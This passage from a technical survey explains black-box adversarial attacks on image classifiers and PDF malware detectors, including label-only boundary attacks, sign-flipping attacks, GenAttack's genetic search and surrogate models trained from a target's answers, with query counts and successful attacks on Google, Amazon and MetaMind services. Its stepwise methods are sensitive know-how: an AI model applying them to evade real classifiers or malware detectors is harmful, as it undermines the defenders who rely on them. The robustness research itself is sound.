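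An attack that ignores gradients can also get past a defence that only masks them. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 to attack an MNIST model that its developers had adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ budget. PGD from 100 random starts reduced the model's accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. A black-box method that estimates gradients from scores did about as well as PGD, reducing accuracy to 32.4%. This is expected, because estimated gradients are as useless as computed ones where the loss is nearly flat.

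More recent score attacks search for changes other than pixel noise. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026), a language model proposes edits to the background, the weather or an object's material, and an image editor carries them out. The attack uses the target's scores to choose which edits to refine or combine, with at most 100 queries per picture. It had a higher success rate than four earlier methods that use generative models against each of the eight classifiers tested. But it has no pixel budget and relies on a language model to judge whether the edited picture still fits its label, so its success rates are not comparable with those for an ε of 0.05.

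### Following the decision boundary with labels alone

Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the model's label changes. Close to this boundary, a tiny change to an image can flip its label.

Ilyas and colleagues adapted NES to this setting by constructing a score from labels. The attacker makes 50 copies of a picture, adds slight random noise to each, and counts how many receive the target label. The count is higher for a picture deep inside the target class than for one near its edge. Each score takes 50 queries and each gradient estimate takes 50 scores, so one step takes 2,500 queries. The targeted attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, but took a median of 2.7 million queries.

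*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which is designed for cases where the attacker sees only the target's labels. It starts from a picture that already has a wrong label and makes it resemble the original photograph, whereas most attacks start from the photograph and change it until the label is wrong. For an untargeted attack, the starting picture is random noise that the target does not label as a cat. For a targeted attack, it is any picture with the desired label, such as a real photograph of a fire engine.

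From there the attack takes a random walk. It first takes a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph. If the label is still wrong, it takes a smaller step towards the photograph and queries again, keeping only moves that leave the label wrong. It adjusts its step sizes along the way. Near a flat stretch of boundary, about half the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary is curving within the length of a step, so the attack shortens its steps. It stops when it can get no closer.

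Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack's perturbations with those of white-box attacks on 250 ImageNet pictures. On all three networks, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than the Carlini-Wagner attack and larger ones than DeepFool, another gradient attack. An attacker could therefore find very small perturbations without seeing a network's parameters or scores, but the search was slow because the attack had to guess each direction.

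HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published in 2019, replaces the guesses with an estimate of which way the boundary faces. It works as follows:

1. Find a starting picture with a wrong label, as in the Boundary Attack.
2. Find the boundary by binary search on the line between that picture and the original. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line's length.
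3. From the boundary, query many pictures that differ by small random patterns. Multiply each pattern by +1 if the label is wrong and by −1 if it is right, then average. The average approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing into the region of wrong labels.
4. Step in that direction, then search back towards the original. The new crossing point is normally closer to the original than the old one. Return to step 3.

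Step 3 resembles NES with each slope reduced to a plus or a minus, which loses surprisingly little accuracy. If the boundary is flat and the picture lies exactly on it, the averaged labels align with the true direction about 80% as well as NES does with the same number of patterns. Label-only attacks need many of their extra queries because the attacker has to find the boundary again after every step and starts from a picture that looks nothing like the original.

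### Sign-flipping attacks

The attacker can also use binary search to turn labels into a number, by finding how far the picture has to move in a given direction before its label flips. Directions with shorter distances are better. Sign-flipping attacks search for such a direction among those that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so each direction is a list of plus and minus signs.

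The RayS attack begins with every sign positive. It divides the list of signs into halves, flips the signs in one half, and keeps the flip if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary. After trying both halves, it repeats the process with quarters, then eighths, and so on.

In a small example, a picture has four pixel values and a cat score of 80, and its label changes once the score reaches zero. Raising each value by one unit changes the score by +3, −1, −4 and −2 respectively. With the signs (+, +, +, +), each unit of movement lowers the score by 4, so the boundary is 20 units away. Flipping the first half gives (−, −, +, +) and a distance of 10, so the attack keeps that change. Flipping the second half as well would make the score rise, so the attack rejects it. The attack then tries flipping single values, and only flipping the second helps, giving (−, +, +, +) and a distance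 of 8. No other list of signs gives a shorter distance, and the attacker found this one using only labels, while the fast gradient sign method would have computed the same list from the gradient.

This holds for any linear model, because the distance to the boundary is shortest in the direction where all the changes push the same way. In January 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* extended the argument to neural networks. It proves that the direction RayS finds approaches the gradient's sign, with an error that depends on how often the attack picks the wrong block. The blocks are essential, because for directions drawn purely at random, the paper's bound requires about 15 trillion draws for an even chance of a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the gradient on a CIFAR-10 picture. The guarantee assumes fairly regular gradients and is only useful if the block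 errors stay small. As with NES, though, an attack can succeed with many signs wrong. The paper cites earlier experiments in which recovering the signs of the largest 20–30% of gradient entries gave success rates above 70%.

The interpretation suggests two ways to save queries: measuring fewer distances and choosing better blocks. *ADBA* (2024) compares two flips at a time by testing both at the same distance. If only one produces a wrong label, that flip is better, and the attacker doesn't need to measure either distance exactly. The choice of blocks matters because flipping a block whose pixels have gradients of opposite signs helps with some pixels and hurts with others. The effects partly cancel, as they did for the first two values in the example.

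DPAttack, the method in the January 2026 paper, addresses the problem with blocks by generating its starting signs from the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail, without any queries, and then flipping whole runs of equal signs together. On ImageNet, this leaves roughly 6,000 to 20,000 units to adjust instead of 150,000 numbers. On ResNet-50, its starting direction reached the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's, so an attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.05 has to reduce the distance by much less.

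The paper ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with that budget and several query limits:

| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is greatest when queries are scarce and disappears when they are plentiful. It was also modest against an adversarially trained ImageNet model, where DPAttack's success rate was 48.5% within 1,000 queries, compared with 45.0% for ADBA. The HopSkipJump figures look suspicious. Its success rate rose only from 15.0% to 21.0% between 100 and 5,000 queries, but an attack that keeps shrinking its perturbation should gain more from fifty times as many queries, so the test may not show it at its best. The paper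 also reports attacks on commercial services. DPAttack succeeded every time against Google Cloud Vision, with an average of 19 queries. A provider that hides its scores can therefore no longer assume that untargeted attacks will need thousands of queries, although a defence that looks for long series of similar images may still detect the attacker.

### When the service returns only the top score

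Top-k feedback hardly hinders an untargeted attack, because "tabby cat" remains the top label, with its score visible, until the attack succeeds. It is a much greater obstacle to a targeted attack. If the service returns only the top label and its score, an attacker who starts from the cat photograph cannot see the score for the target label, "fire engine".

Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting, like the Boundary Attack, from a picture of the target class. Their attack alternates between using NES to raise the target label's score and moving the picture closer to the original, always keeping the target label among those returned. With only the top score visible, it succeeded on 93.6% of pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as with all the scores. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision without knowing its list of labels or how it computed scores. Starting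 from a photograph of a dog, they made a picture that looked like a group of skiers but received the label "dog" with a score of 91%. They used a budget of 0.1 for this attack, twice that of their ImageNet tests.

In their top-k experiment, introduced in the opening section, Suya and colleagues put Square Attack into the same scheme. Their version starts from a picture of the target class and uses random squares to raise that class's score before moving closer to the original. The NES attack moves closer whenever its loss falls below a fixed threshold, but this rule made Square Attack worse. They replaced the fixed threshold with one that halves after ten consecutive iterations without progress. This version beat NES but mostly lost to SignFlip, which keeps the target label on top throughout.

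The likely explanation is the change of starting point. Square Attack is fast because it starts at the original photograph and uses the whole budget at once. When the target label has to stay on top, the attacker must start far away and approach along the boundary, which is the problem that label-only attacks were built to solve. A better top-k attack might therefore begin with a label-only method and use the score to choose between its moves, instead of adapting a full-score method to missing scores. Suya and colleagues suggest adding the score to label-only attacks, but report that this was not straightforward in their preliminary attempts. They also recommend testing each new attack against methods that use less information than it does; their own version would have looked like a clear success if they had compared it only with NES.

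The table below lists the query counts. Only rows from the same test are comparable, because tests differ in goal, budget or query limit. The counts for Square Attack and the sign-flipping attacks cover only successful attempts.

| Test | Feedback | Method | Queries | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted, Inception-v3, ℓ∞ budget 0.05 | All scores | NES | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| Same test | Top score only | NES, starting from the target class | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
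| Same test, but 100 pictures instead of 1,000 | Label only | NES with a score built from labels | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
| Untargeted, Inception-v3, no fixed budget | All scores | ZOO | At most 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Untargeted, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 0.05, limit 10,000 | All scores | Square Attack | Median 11 | 100% |
| Untargeted, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 0.05, limit 1,000 | Label only | HopSkipJump | Median 150 | 20.5% |
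| Same test | Label only | RayS | Median 226 | 89.5% |
| Same test | Label only | ADBA | Median 97 | 93.5% |
| Same test | Label only | DPAttack | Median 36 | 97.5% |

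## Black-box attacks by genetic algorithm

Square Attack works on a single picture and keeps a random change if it helps. A genetic algorithm works on several altered pictures at once and makes new ones by combining the old, in loose imitation of natural selection. It uses the target's scores only to compare pictures with one another, so it needs neither a gradient nor an estimate of one. (NES, despite the "evolution" in its name, averages its trials into a gradient estimate.)

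The set of pictures is the population, each picture is a candidate, and each round of the search is a generation. A fitness function scores each candidate by how close it is to fooling the target. Selection picks parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates. Crossover builds a child by taking some pixel values from one parent and the rest from the other, and mutation then adds random noise to the child. Many versions also use elitism, copying the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation so the search never loses its best result.

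### How GenAttack works

Alzantot, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used this method for targeted attacks on image classifiers. The attacker sees the score of every class and has an ℓ∞ budget ε. To get the label "fire engine" for a photograph of a cat, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Make six copies of the photograph and add random noise to each, within the budget.
2. Query the target with every candidate and calculate its fitness: the logarithm of the score for "fire engine" minus the logarithm of the highest score for any other label.
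3. If the fittest candidate receives the label "fire engine", stop.
4. Otherwise, copy that candidate into the next generation.
5. For each of the five remaining places, draw two parents, with a probability that rises with fitness.
6. Build a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other, more often from the fitter one.
7. Add noise to a random share of the child's values.
8. Clip any value that differs from the original photograph by more than ε, and return to step 2.

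The released code, the UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), uses a slightly different fitness function, the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), which compares the confidence p in the target label with the total confidence in all other labels. The code then divides each fitness value by a "temperature" of 0.3 and applies softmax to get selection probabilities.

The logarithm matters most at the start, when the target label has almost no confidence. In the ZOO experiment, "grand piano" began at 0.0006%. If one candidate doubles that to 0.0012%, its log-odds rise by about 0.69, and softmax makes it ten times as likely as the others to become a parent. Huawei's reimplementation in MindSpore, *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), subtracts the confidences without taking logarithms. The same doubling then changes the fitness by about 0.00001, so parent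 selection is practically random until the target label gains some confidence.

### One generation with six candidates

Suppose the six candidates receive the following (invented) scores. The last column gives the chance that each draw of a parent picks that candidate.

| Candidate | Confidence in "fire engine" | Fitness (log-odds) | Chance per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | −3.89 | 46.2% |
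| 2 | 1.6% | −4.12 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 1.5% | −4.18 | 17.4% |
| 4 | 1.2% | −4.41 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | −4.60 | 4.4% |
| 6 | 0.8% | −4.82 | 2.1% |

Candidate 1 goes into the next generation unchanged. If the parents of the first child are candidates 1 and 4, the code takes each of the child's values from candidate 1 with probability 46.2 / (46.2 + 8.2), or about 85%, and from candidate 4 otherwise.

Consider three of the picture's values, originally 100, 150 and 200, with ε = 8. Candidate 1 changes them by +5, −8 and +2, and candidate 4 by −3, +4 and +7. The child happens to take the first two changes from candidate 1 and the third from candidate 4, which gives +5, −8 and +7. Mutation then adds 2 to the first and 3 to the third, making them +7 and +10. The last exceeds the budget, so clipping reduces it to +8, and the target receives 107, 142 and 208. (The released code clips only the picture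 it sends. The stored change stays at +10, and later children can inherit it.)

The attack makes four more children in the same way and queries the model with all five. If the best child beats candidate 1's score of 2.0%, for example by scoring 2.3%, it becomes the new elite. Otherwise, candidate 1 remains the elite for another generation.

Crossover contributes less than the biological analogy suggests. With a linear model, if a child takes 85% of its values from one parent, its expected score is 85% of that parent's score plus 15% of the other's. Crossover therefore doesn't improve the average score, and the search advances only because some children score higher than expected by chance and selection keeps them. With the probabilities in the table, the two draws also pick the same candidate about 30% of the time, and the child is then just a mutated copy, as in random search.

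### An error in the crossover formula

The paper gives a different crossover probability from the code. It takes each value from parent 1 with probability

fitness(parent 1) / (fitness(parent 1) + fitness(parent 2))

The formula favors the better parent only when fitness is positive, and GenAttack's fitness is negative until the attack succeeds. For candidates 1 and 4, the formula gives candidate 1 a share of 3.89 / (3.89 + 4.41), or 47%, so the worse parent contributes more. The error grows as the attack gets closer to success. A candidate with a fitness of −0.1, almost classified as the target label, would contribute only 2.4% of the values when paired with one at −4.

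Selection has the same problem if the paper's "normalizing" of the fitness values means dividing each value by their sum. Candidate 6, the worst, would then have an 18.5% chance of being selected in each draw, and candidate 1 only 15.0%.

If the fitness values have opposite signs, the formula doesn't give a probability. For example, +1 and −3 produce −0.5. This can't happen in the basic attack, because a positive fitness means that the model already ranks the target label first, so the search stops. It could happen against a randomised defence, where Alzantot and colleagues count an adversarial example as successful only if it gets the target label three times in a row, because a candidate could have a positive average fitness and still fail that test.

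The released code avoids this by using the softmax selection probabilities in the ratio, and MindSpore does the same. The error therefore probably didn't affect the published results, at least on ImageNet, where the main median of 11,081 queries matches the way the code counts them. The code counts one query at the start and five per generation, since it doesn't need to query the elite again, and 11,081 is exactly 5 × 2,216 + 1. But someone who implemented the attack from the paper alone could produce a search that favours its worst candidates.

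### Query counts

Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO on 1,000 MNIST digits, 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 100 ImageNet photographs, all of which the target model classified correctly. They drew a random target label for each picture. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, they set the budget to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for the others, to match the average ℓ∞ size of ZOO's successful changes. GenAttack could make at most 100,000 queries per picture on the two smaller datasets and a million on ImageNet.

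| Target | Attack | Success | Median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST network | ZOO | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| | GenAttack | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 network | ZOO | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| | GenAttack | 96.5% | 804 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| | Basic genetic algorithm | 100% | 97,493 |
| | GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 |

At six queries per generation, the median attack takes 166 generations on MNIST and 134 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the median is 2,216 generations under the code's counting rule, compared with roughly 16,000 to 19,500 for the basic version, depending on whether the count includes the elite. At Clarifai's price, 11,081 queries would cost about $27, and ZOO's 2.6 million would cost about $6,300.

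A larger population explores more possibilities per generation, but each additional candidate requires another query. In a test on 20 pictures, Alzantot and colleagues found that larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries overall, and they chose a population of six as a compromise.

On ImageNet, the full version of GenAttack makes two changes to the basic genetic algorithm. It evolves a noise pattern of 96 by 96 pixels and enlarges it to 299 by 299, which reduces the number of values from 268,203 to 27,648. It also reduces mutation when progress stalls, because large mutations speed up the search early on but later mostly spoil what it has found. At first, half of a child's values mutate, by up to 0.4ε. Whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations, the attack cuts both the share of values that mutate and the maximum change by a tenth, down to minimums of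 10% and 0.15ε.

Together the changes reduced the median number of queries nearly ninefold, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The basic version may also have had a poorly chosen mutation rate. An early version of the paper reports the same 97,493 queries with a rate of 0.0001, at which mutation changes only about 27 of the values a child inherits from its parents. Alzantot's instructions for *GenAttack* use a rate of 0.005 for the basic version, and the gap there is smaller. Getting an image of a squirrel classified as a parking meter took 74,171 queries without the two changes and 11,696 with them.

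### How good the comparison is

All the medians exclude failed attacks. This makes ZOO look better than it was on ImageNet, where it succeeded on only 18 of 100 images, presumably the easier ones. GenAttack succeeded on all 100, so its median there doesn't have this bias.

But ZOO was a weak baseline. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) call its value-by-value slope estimates inefficient in *AutoZOOM*. AutoZOOM instead measures the slope along a random direction that changes the whole picture, and it works on a smaller perturbation that it enlarges afterwards. On all three datasets, it needed at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO on average. ZOO's five authors were among the first to develop replacements for it, with four working on AutoZOOM and the fifth on GenAttack.

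Alzantot and colleagues also compared GenAttack with these newer methods on Inception-v3. GenAttack needed a median of 11,081 queries, compared with 14,737 for NES, which had the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and 13,099 for AutoZOOM, which did not have that limit and changed some values by as much as 0.75. GenAttack's median is 25% lower than that of NES, a much smaller gain than the factor of 236 over ZOO. The gain over NES may be smaller still, because Ilyas and colleagues reported a median of 11,550 for NES on 1,000 other pictures. GenAttack's median is only 4% below that, a difference that could easily come from the choice of pictures.

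The basic genetic algorithm needed more than six times as many queries as NES. GenAttack's small lead over NES therefore depends on its smaller search space and adaptive mutation, neither of which NES had. Tu and colleagues point out that their method of shrinking the search space would work with NES too. A fair test of evolution against gradient estimation would use the same 96-by-96 grid for both attacks. NES might well win that test, partly because it also uses patterns that lower the score, which a genetic algorithm mostly discards.

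### Attacks on defended models

Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples made on other models to the training data. It was the strongest defence against transferred examples in a 2017 competition. Against a model with this defence, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of the 100 ImageNet pictures, while ZOO succeeded on 6%. GenAttack needed a median of 21,966 queries, about twice as many as without the defence. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded every time, so the model wasn't robust to examples made directly on it, which is how GenAttack makes them.

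Alzantot and colleagues also attacked three defences that process the picture before classification. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Total variance minimization drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest.

| Defence | Budget | Success on CIFAR-10 (median queries) | Success on ImageNet (median queries) |
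| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% (2,796) | 95% (16,301) |
| JPEG compression | 0.15 | 88% (3,541) | 89% (23,822) |
| Total variance minimization | 0.15 | 70% (188,416) | not tested |

On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% of pictures against bit-depth reduction and on none against JPEG compression. It did worse than GenAttack because it tries much smaller changes. Rounding pixel values to 16 levels puts the levels 17 units apart on the scale of 0 to 255, and ZOO's test steps of about 0.03 units almost never change the rounded value. GenAttack's budget of 0.05 is nearly 13 units, and no value is more than 8.5 units from a point where the rounding changes, so many of its mutations alter the classifier's input. A mutation that rounding removes wastes part of a query but doesn't mislead the search, which only compares candidates' scores.

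For the same reason, a genetic algorithm treats the defence and the model as one function, so the attacker does not need to know that a defence exists, let alone find a smooth replacement for it. Any attack that uses only comparisons, including Square Attack, has this advantage.

Random defences are harder to attack because they make comparisons between candidates unreliable. The same picture gets a different score each time, so a mediocre candidate can become the elite by luck. GenAttack queries each candidate 32 times and averages the fitness, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 5.7. This takes many queries. The CIFAR-10 median is 188,416, or 5,888 evaluations of 32 queries each. That median covers only the 70% of attacks that succeeded, so the typical picture would need more.

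The success rates against JPEG compression and total variance minimization are weaker evidence against these defences than they seem, because the budget was three times as large as in the undefended tests. Nobody had retrained the CIFAR-10 model on reconstructed pictures, so total variance minimization also reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 80% to 40%, and a company would be unlikely to deploy the defence in that form.

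### Malware, single pixels and words

Evolutionary attacks on classifiers predate GenAttack. In 2016, Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans used genetic programming, in which the candidates are structured objects such as programs or documents, against two detectors of malicious PDF files. Their method edited parts of a file, kept the versions that the detector scored as more harmless, and checked in an isolated environment that each version still behaved maliciously. Gradients are of little help here because an object can't be partly added to a PDF file, and because one of the detectors consisted of decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Genetic attacks have remained a standard tool for testing malware detectors, and the library secml_malware includes one.

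The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai, published in a journal in 2019, uses differential evolution, a related method that makes new candidates from the differences between old ones. Each candidate is five numbers: two for a pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack can change that pixel by any amount. The difficult part is finding the right position, and a search over five numbers can try many positions.

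Text poses the same difficulty as PDF files, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which shares several authors with GenAttack, uses a genetic algorithm to replace words with others of similar meaning, aiming to change as few as possible and keep the sentence grammatical. Crossover is riskier for text than for pictures, because two acceptable sentences can produce a child in which the replaced words no longer fit together, while mixing two pictures within an ℓ∞ budget always gives another picture within it. TextAttack, a library that reimplements the attack, therefore has an option to check each child against the constraints after crossover. Its version of the attack uses 60 candidates and at most 20 generations by default, a much larger population and a much shorter run than GenAttack's.

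### Evolutionary search in 2025 and 2026

For pixel changes within a fixed budget, random search has overtaken genetic algorithms. In their *SoK*, Suya and colleagues list genetic algorithms among the classical techniques and call the newer random-search attacks the state of the art when the attacker sees full scores and, for ℓ∞ budgets, when the attacker sees only labels. Square Attack's median of 11 queries comes from an untargeted test, so it is not comparable with GenAttack's 11,081. The reasons for the change are fairly clear. Random search can build on an improvement after a single query, while GenAttack evaluates five children before it chooses parents again. More importantly, Square Attack's designers concentrated on the shape of each proposed change. GenAttack also did this to some extent, by enlarging its noise pattern so that each number controls a patch about three pixels wide.

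Researchers still use GenAttack to test robustness. In *BreakingBED*, Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) tested compressed networks with four gradient attacks and two gradient-free ones, including GenAttack. Some of their networks restrict weights and internal signals to +1 and −1. The abrupt step between these values can mask gradients, so the gradient-free attacks are a useful check. Work on images also continues, for example in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025). *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) connects evolution strategies with another population method, in which candidates drift towards a weighted average of their positions.

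The case for evolutionary search is now stronger for attacks other than pixel noise. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it suits problems where the attacker sees only outputs and must choose among discrete or structured objects, such as words, documents or sequences of actions. The attacker only has to define how to vary an object and how to score it. Researchers also use evolutionary search to find prompts that expose different kinds of failure in language models.

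Dong and colleagues also recommend keeping a population because an attacker may have conflicting aims, such as a high success rate and a change that nobody notices. A multi-objective algorithm keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on all counts, and leaves the choice between them until the end. Alzantot and colleagues had also presented this as an advantage of populations, but GenAttack doesn't use it. Its fitness is a single number, and it limits the size of the change by clipping.

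The other reason is diversity. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, but a developer testing a model wants to find as many different weaknesses as possible. Quality-diversity algorithms sort candidates by behaviour and keep the best of each kind, even if another kind scores higher. They may use more queries than a search for a single success, but developers can query their own model as often as their computers allow.

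## Training a surrogate on the target's answers

The query attacks in the last two sections need new queries for each picture. An attacker can instead use the target's answers to train a surrogate, then compute gradients on the surrogate for any number of pictures without querying the target again. This attack works only if the adversarial examples transfer to the target.

### Surrogates trained on collected data

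The first attacks of this kind relied on data that the attacker had gathered separately. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Some were small neural networks, and others were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest possible margin. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them may corrupt it, so the attack only added them.

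Each detector was trained on 500 files. The attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and its model type, but not its parameters, and trained a surrogate of the same type on 100 other files, using the labels the detector gave them. Attacks that followed the surrogate's gradient evaded the detectors almost as often as attacks that followed the detector's own gradient. Training the surrogate on the true labels worked about as well, because the detectors classified nearly all the files correctly.

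A surrogate trained on 100 files is unreliable for inputs unlike any of them, and following its gradient can produce such inputs. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's objective that pulls the altered file towards known harmless ones, where the surrogate is more likely to agree with the target. The term made the attack more effective against neural networks but less effective against linear SVMs, because it made the path less direct.

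Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), attacked PDFrate, a working online service that ran 1,000 decision trees on a file and returned the percentage that classed it as malicious. Their surrogate was an SVM, which, unlike decision trees, has a useful gradient. They trained it on about 10,000 labelled files, as many as PDFrate had been trained on, and sent the service only the finished attack files.

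The surrogate was a poor copy that classified only 61% of PDFrate's own training files correctly, and the attackers could change only 68 of the service's 202 features. Even so, the median score PDFrate gave 100 malicious files fell from almost 100% to about 34%. Using a surrogate trained on PDFrate's own data lowered the median to 29%, only slightly better for the attacker.

### Jacobian-based augmentation

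Few attackers have thousands of labelled examples, and image classifiers often need tens of thousands. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed this requirement. Their attacker starts with a few dozen or a few hundred inputs, generates the rest and gets all the labels from the target. The attacker sees only the top label and doesn't know the target's architecture or training data. The method works as follows:

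1. Collect a small set of seed inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Query the target for the label of every input that doesn't have one yet.
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the labelled inputs.
5. Make one new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

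Step 5 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. If Sₖ is the set of inputs after k rounds, the next set is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {x + λ · sign(J[O(x)]) : x in Sₖ}

Here O(x) is the target's label for x, and λ is the step size. J is the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of derivatives with a row for each class and a column for each pixel value. The formula uses only the row for the target's label. Each entry in that row is the rate at which the surrogate's confidence in the label changes as one pixel value changes.

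Suppose the target labels a picture "7", and λ is 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A pixel value of 0.4 becomes 0.5 if raising it increases the surrogate's confidence in "7", and 0.3 if raising it reduces that confidence. The surrogate should be more confident that the new picture is a 7 than it was for the original. If the target labels the new picture "1", the attacker has found a direction in which the two models disagree, and the next round of training can correct the surrogate there. The aim is to copy the target's decision boundaries with few queries, and high accuracy is secondary.

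The attacker has to choose inputs carefully because there are far too many to try. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 28-by-28 greyscale images with 256 levels per pixel. Papernot and colleagues also tried training surrogates on Gaussian noise, but the surrogates failed to learn. They think this is because noise doesn't resemble the inputs the target was built for. A digit classifier labels even random noise as some digit, but an attacker probably learns little from those labels about where the classifier separates a 3 from an 8. Images made by slightly changing real digits stay closer to the boundaries between digits.

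### Keeping the number of queries down

Each round doubles the set, so n seeds require n · 2ᵏ queries after k rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in the companion study *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The set doubles as usual for the first three rounds, but after that only 400 randomly chosen inputs produce a new one in each round. Ten rounds then take

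100 · 2³ + 400 · (10 − 3) = 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries

| Rounds | Queries with doubling | Queries with reservoir sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

Ten rounds would cost about $240 with doubling and less than $3 with sampling, at the Clarifai price quoted earlier and with the first 2,500 queries free.

To draw the sample, the attacker puts the first 400 inputs into a "reservoir" and goes through the others in order. For the 401st input, the attacker draws a random whole number from 1 to 401, and if the number is 400 or less, the new input replaces the one in that position. The 402nd input gets a draw from 1 to 402, and so on. Every input's chance of selection is 400 divided by the size of the set, or one half for a set of 800 and one third for a set of 1,200. Both papers give the chance as 1 divided by the size of the set, which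 must be a mistake because it would select only one input on average. Reservoir sampling is most useful when the length of the list is unknown, but the attacker knows it here, so any method of choosing 400 inputs at random would work.

The second refinement reverses the step every few rounds. With λ = 0.1 and a period of three, the attacker adds 0.1 times the sign for three rounds, subtracts it for three, and then repeats the cycle. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values past 0 or 1, where clipping cancels them. Judging from the formula, reversing may also help because a negative step moves the picture towards the surrogate's boundary, where the target's label is harder to predict and so more informative. A positive step makes the surrogate more confident in the target's label, so it tends to move the picture away from that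 boundary.

The companion study measured the surrogates' fidelity on the MNIST test digits. The surrogates in the table are neural networks trained for nine rounds, which took 51,200 queries with doubling and 3,200 with sampling. The targets include logistic regression (a linear model followed by softmax) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training example.

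| Target | Fixed step | Alternating step | Alternating step and sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 78.0% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Logistic regression | 82.2% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| SVM | 79.7% | 83.8% | 77.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.8% | 85.7% | 82.5% |
| Decision tree | 62.8% | 61.1% | 48.6% |

The alternating step improved fidelity for every target except the decision tree. With both refinements, the surrogate beat the original method on three of the five targets while using a sixteenth as many queries. It did much worse on the decision tree, possibly because learning a tree's abrupt boundaries takes more examples.

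### Attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

To test the method on a model whose architecture and training process they could not see, Papernot and colleagues used MetaMind, a company that automatically trained deep networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later had access to a classifier that returned only labels and had 94.97% accuracy.

They trained one surrogate starting from 150 digits in the MNIST test set. For another, they started from 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad, to check that the attack didn't depend on seeds similar to the target's training data. After six rounds, they applied the fast gradient sign method to each surrogate, using all 10,000 test digits and ε = 0.3. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples from the first surrogate and 78.72% of those from the second.

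Papernot and colleagues then had Amazon and Google train digit classifiers in the same way. They attacked these classifiers starting from 100 seed examples, this time comparing two types of surrogate.

| Queries | Amazon: neural-network surrogate | Amazon: logistic-regression surrogate | Google: neural-network surrogate | Google: logistic-regression surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
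| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation showed that its service used logistic regression, which may explain why a surrogate of the same type performed so well with 800 queries. Google did not disclose its method. The 800 queries were enough to attack all 10,000 digits.

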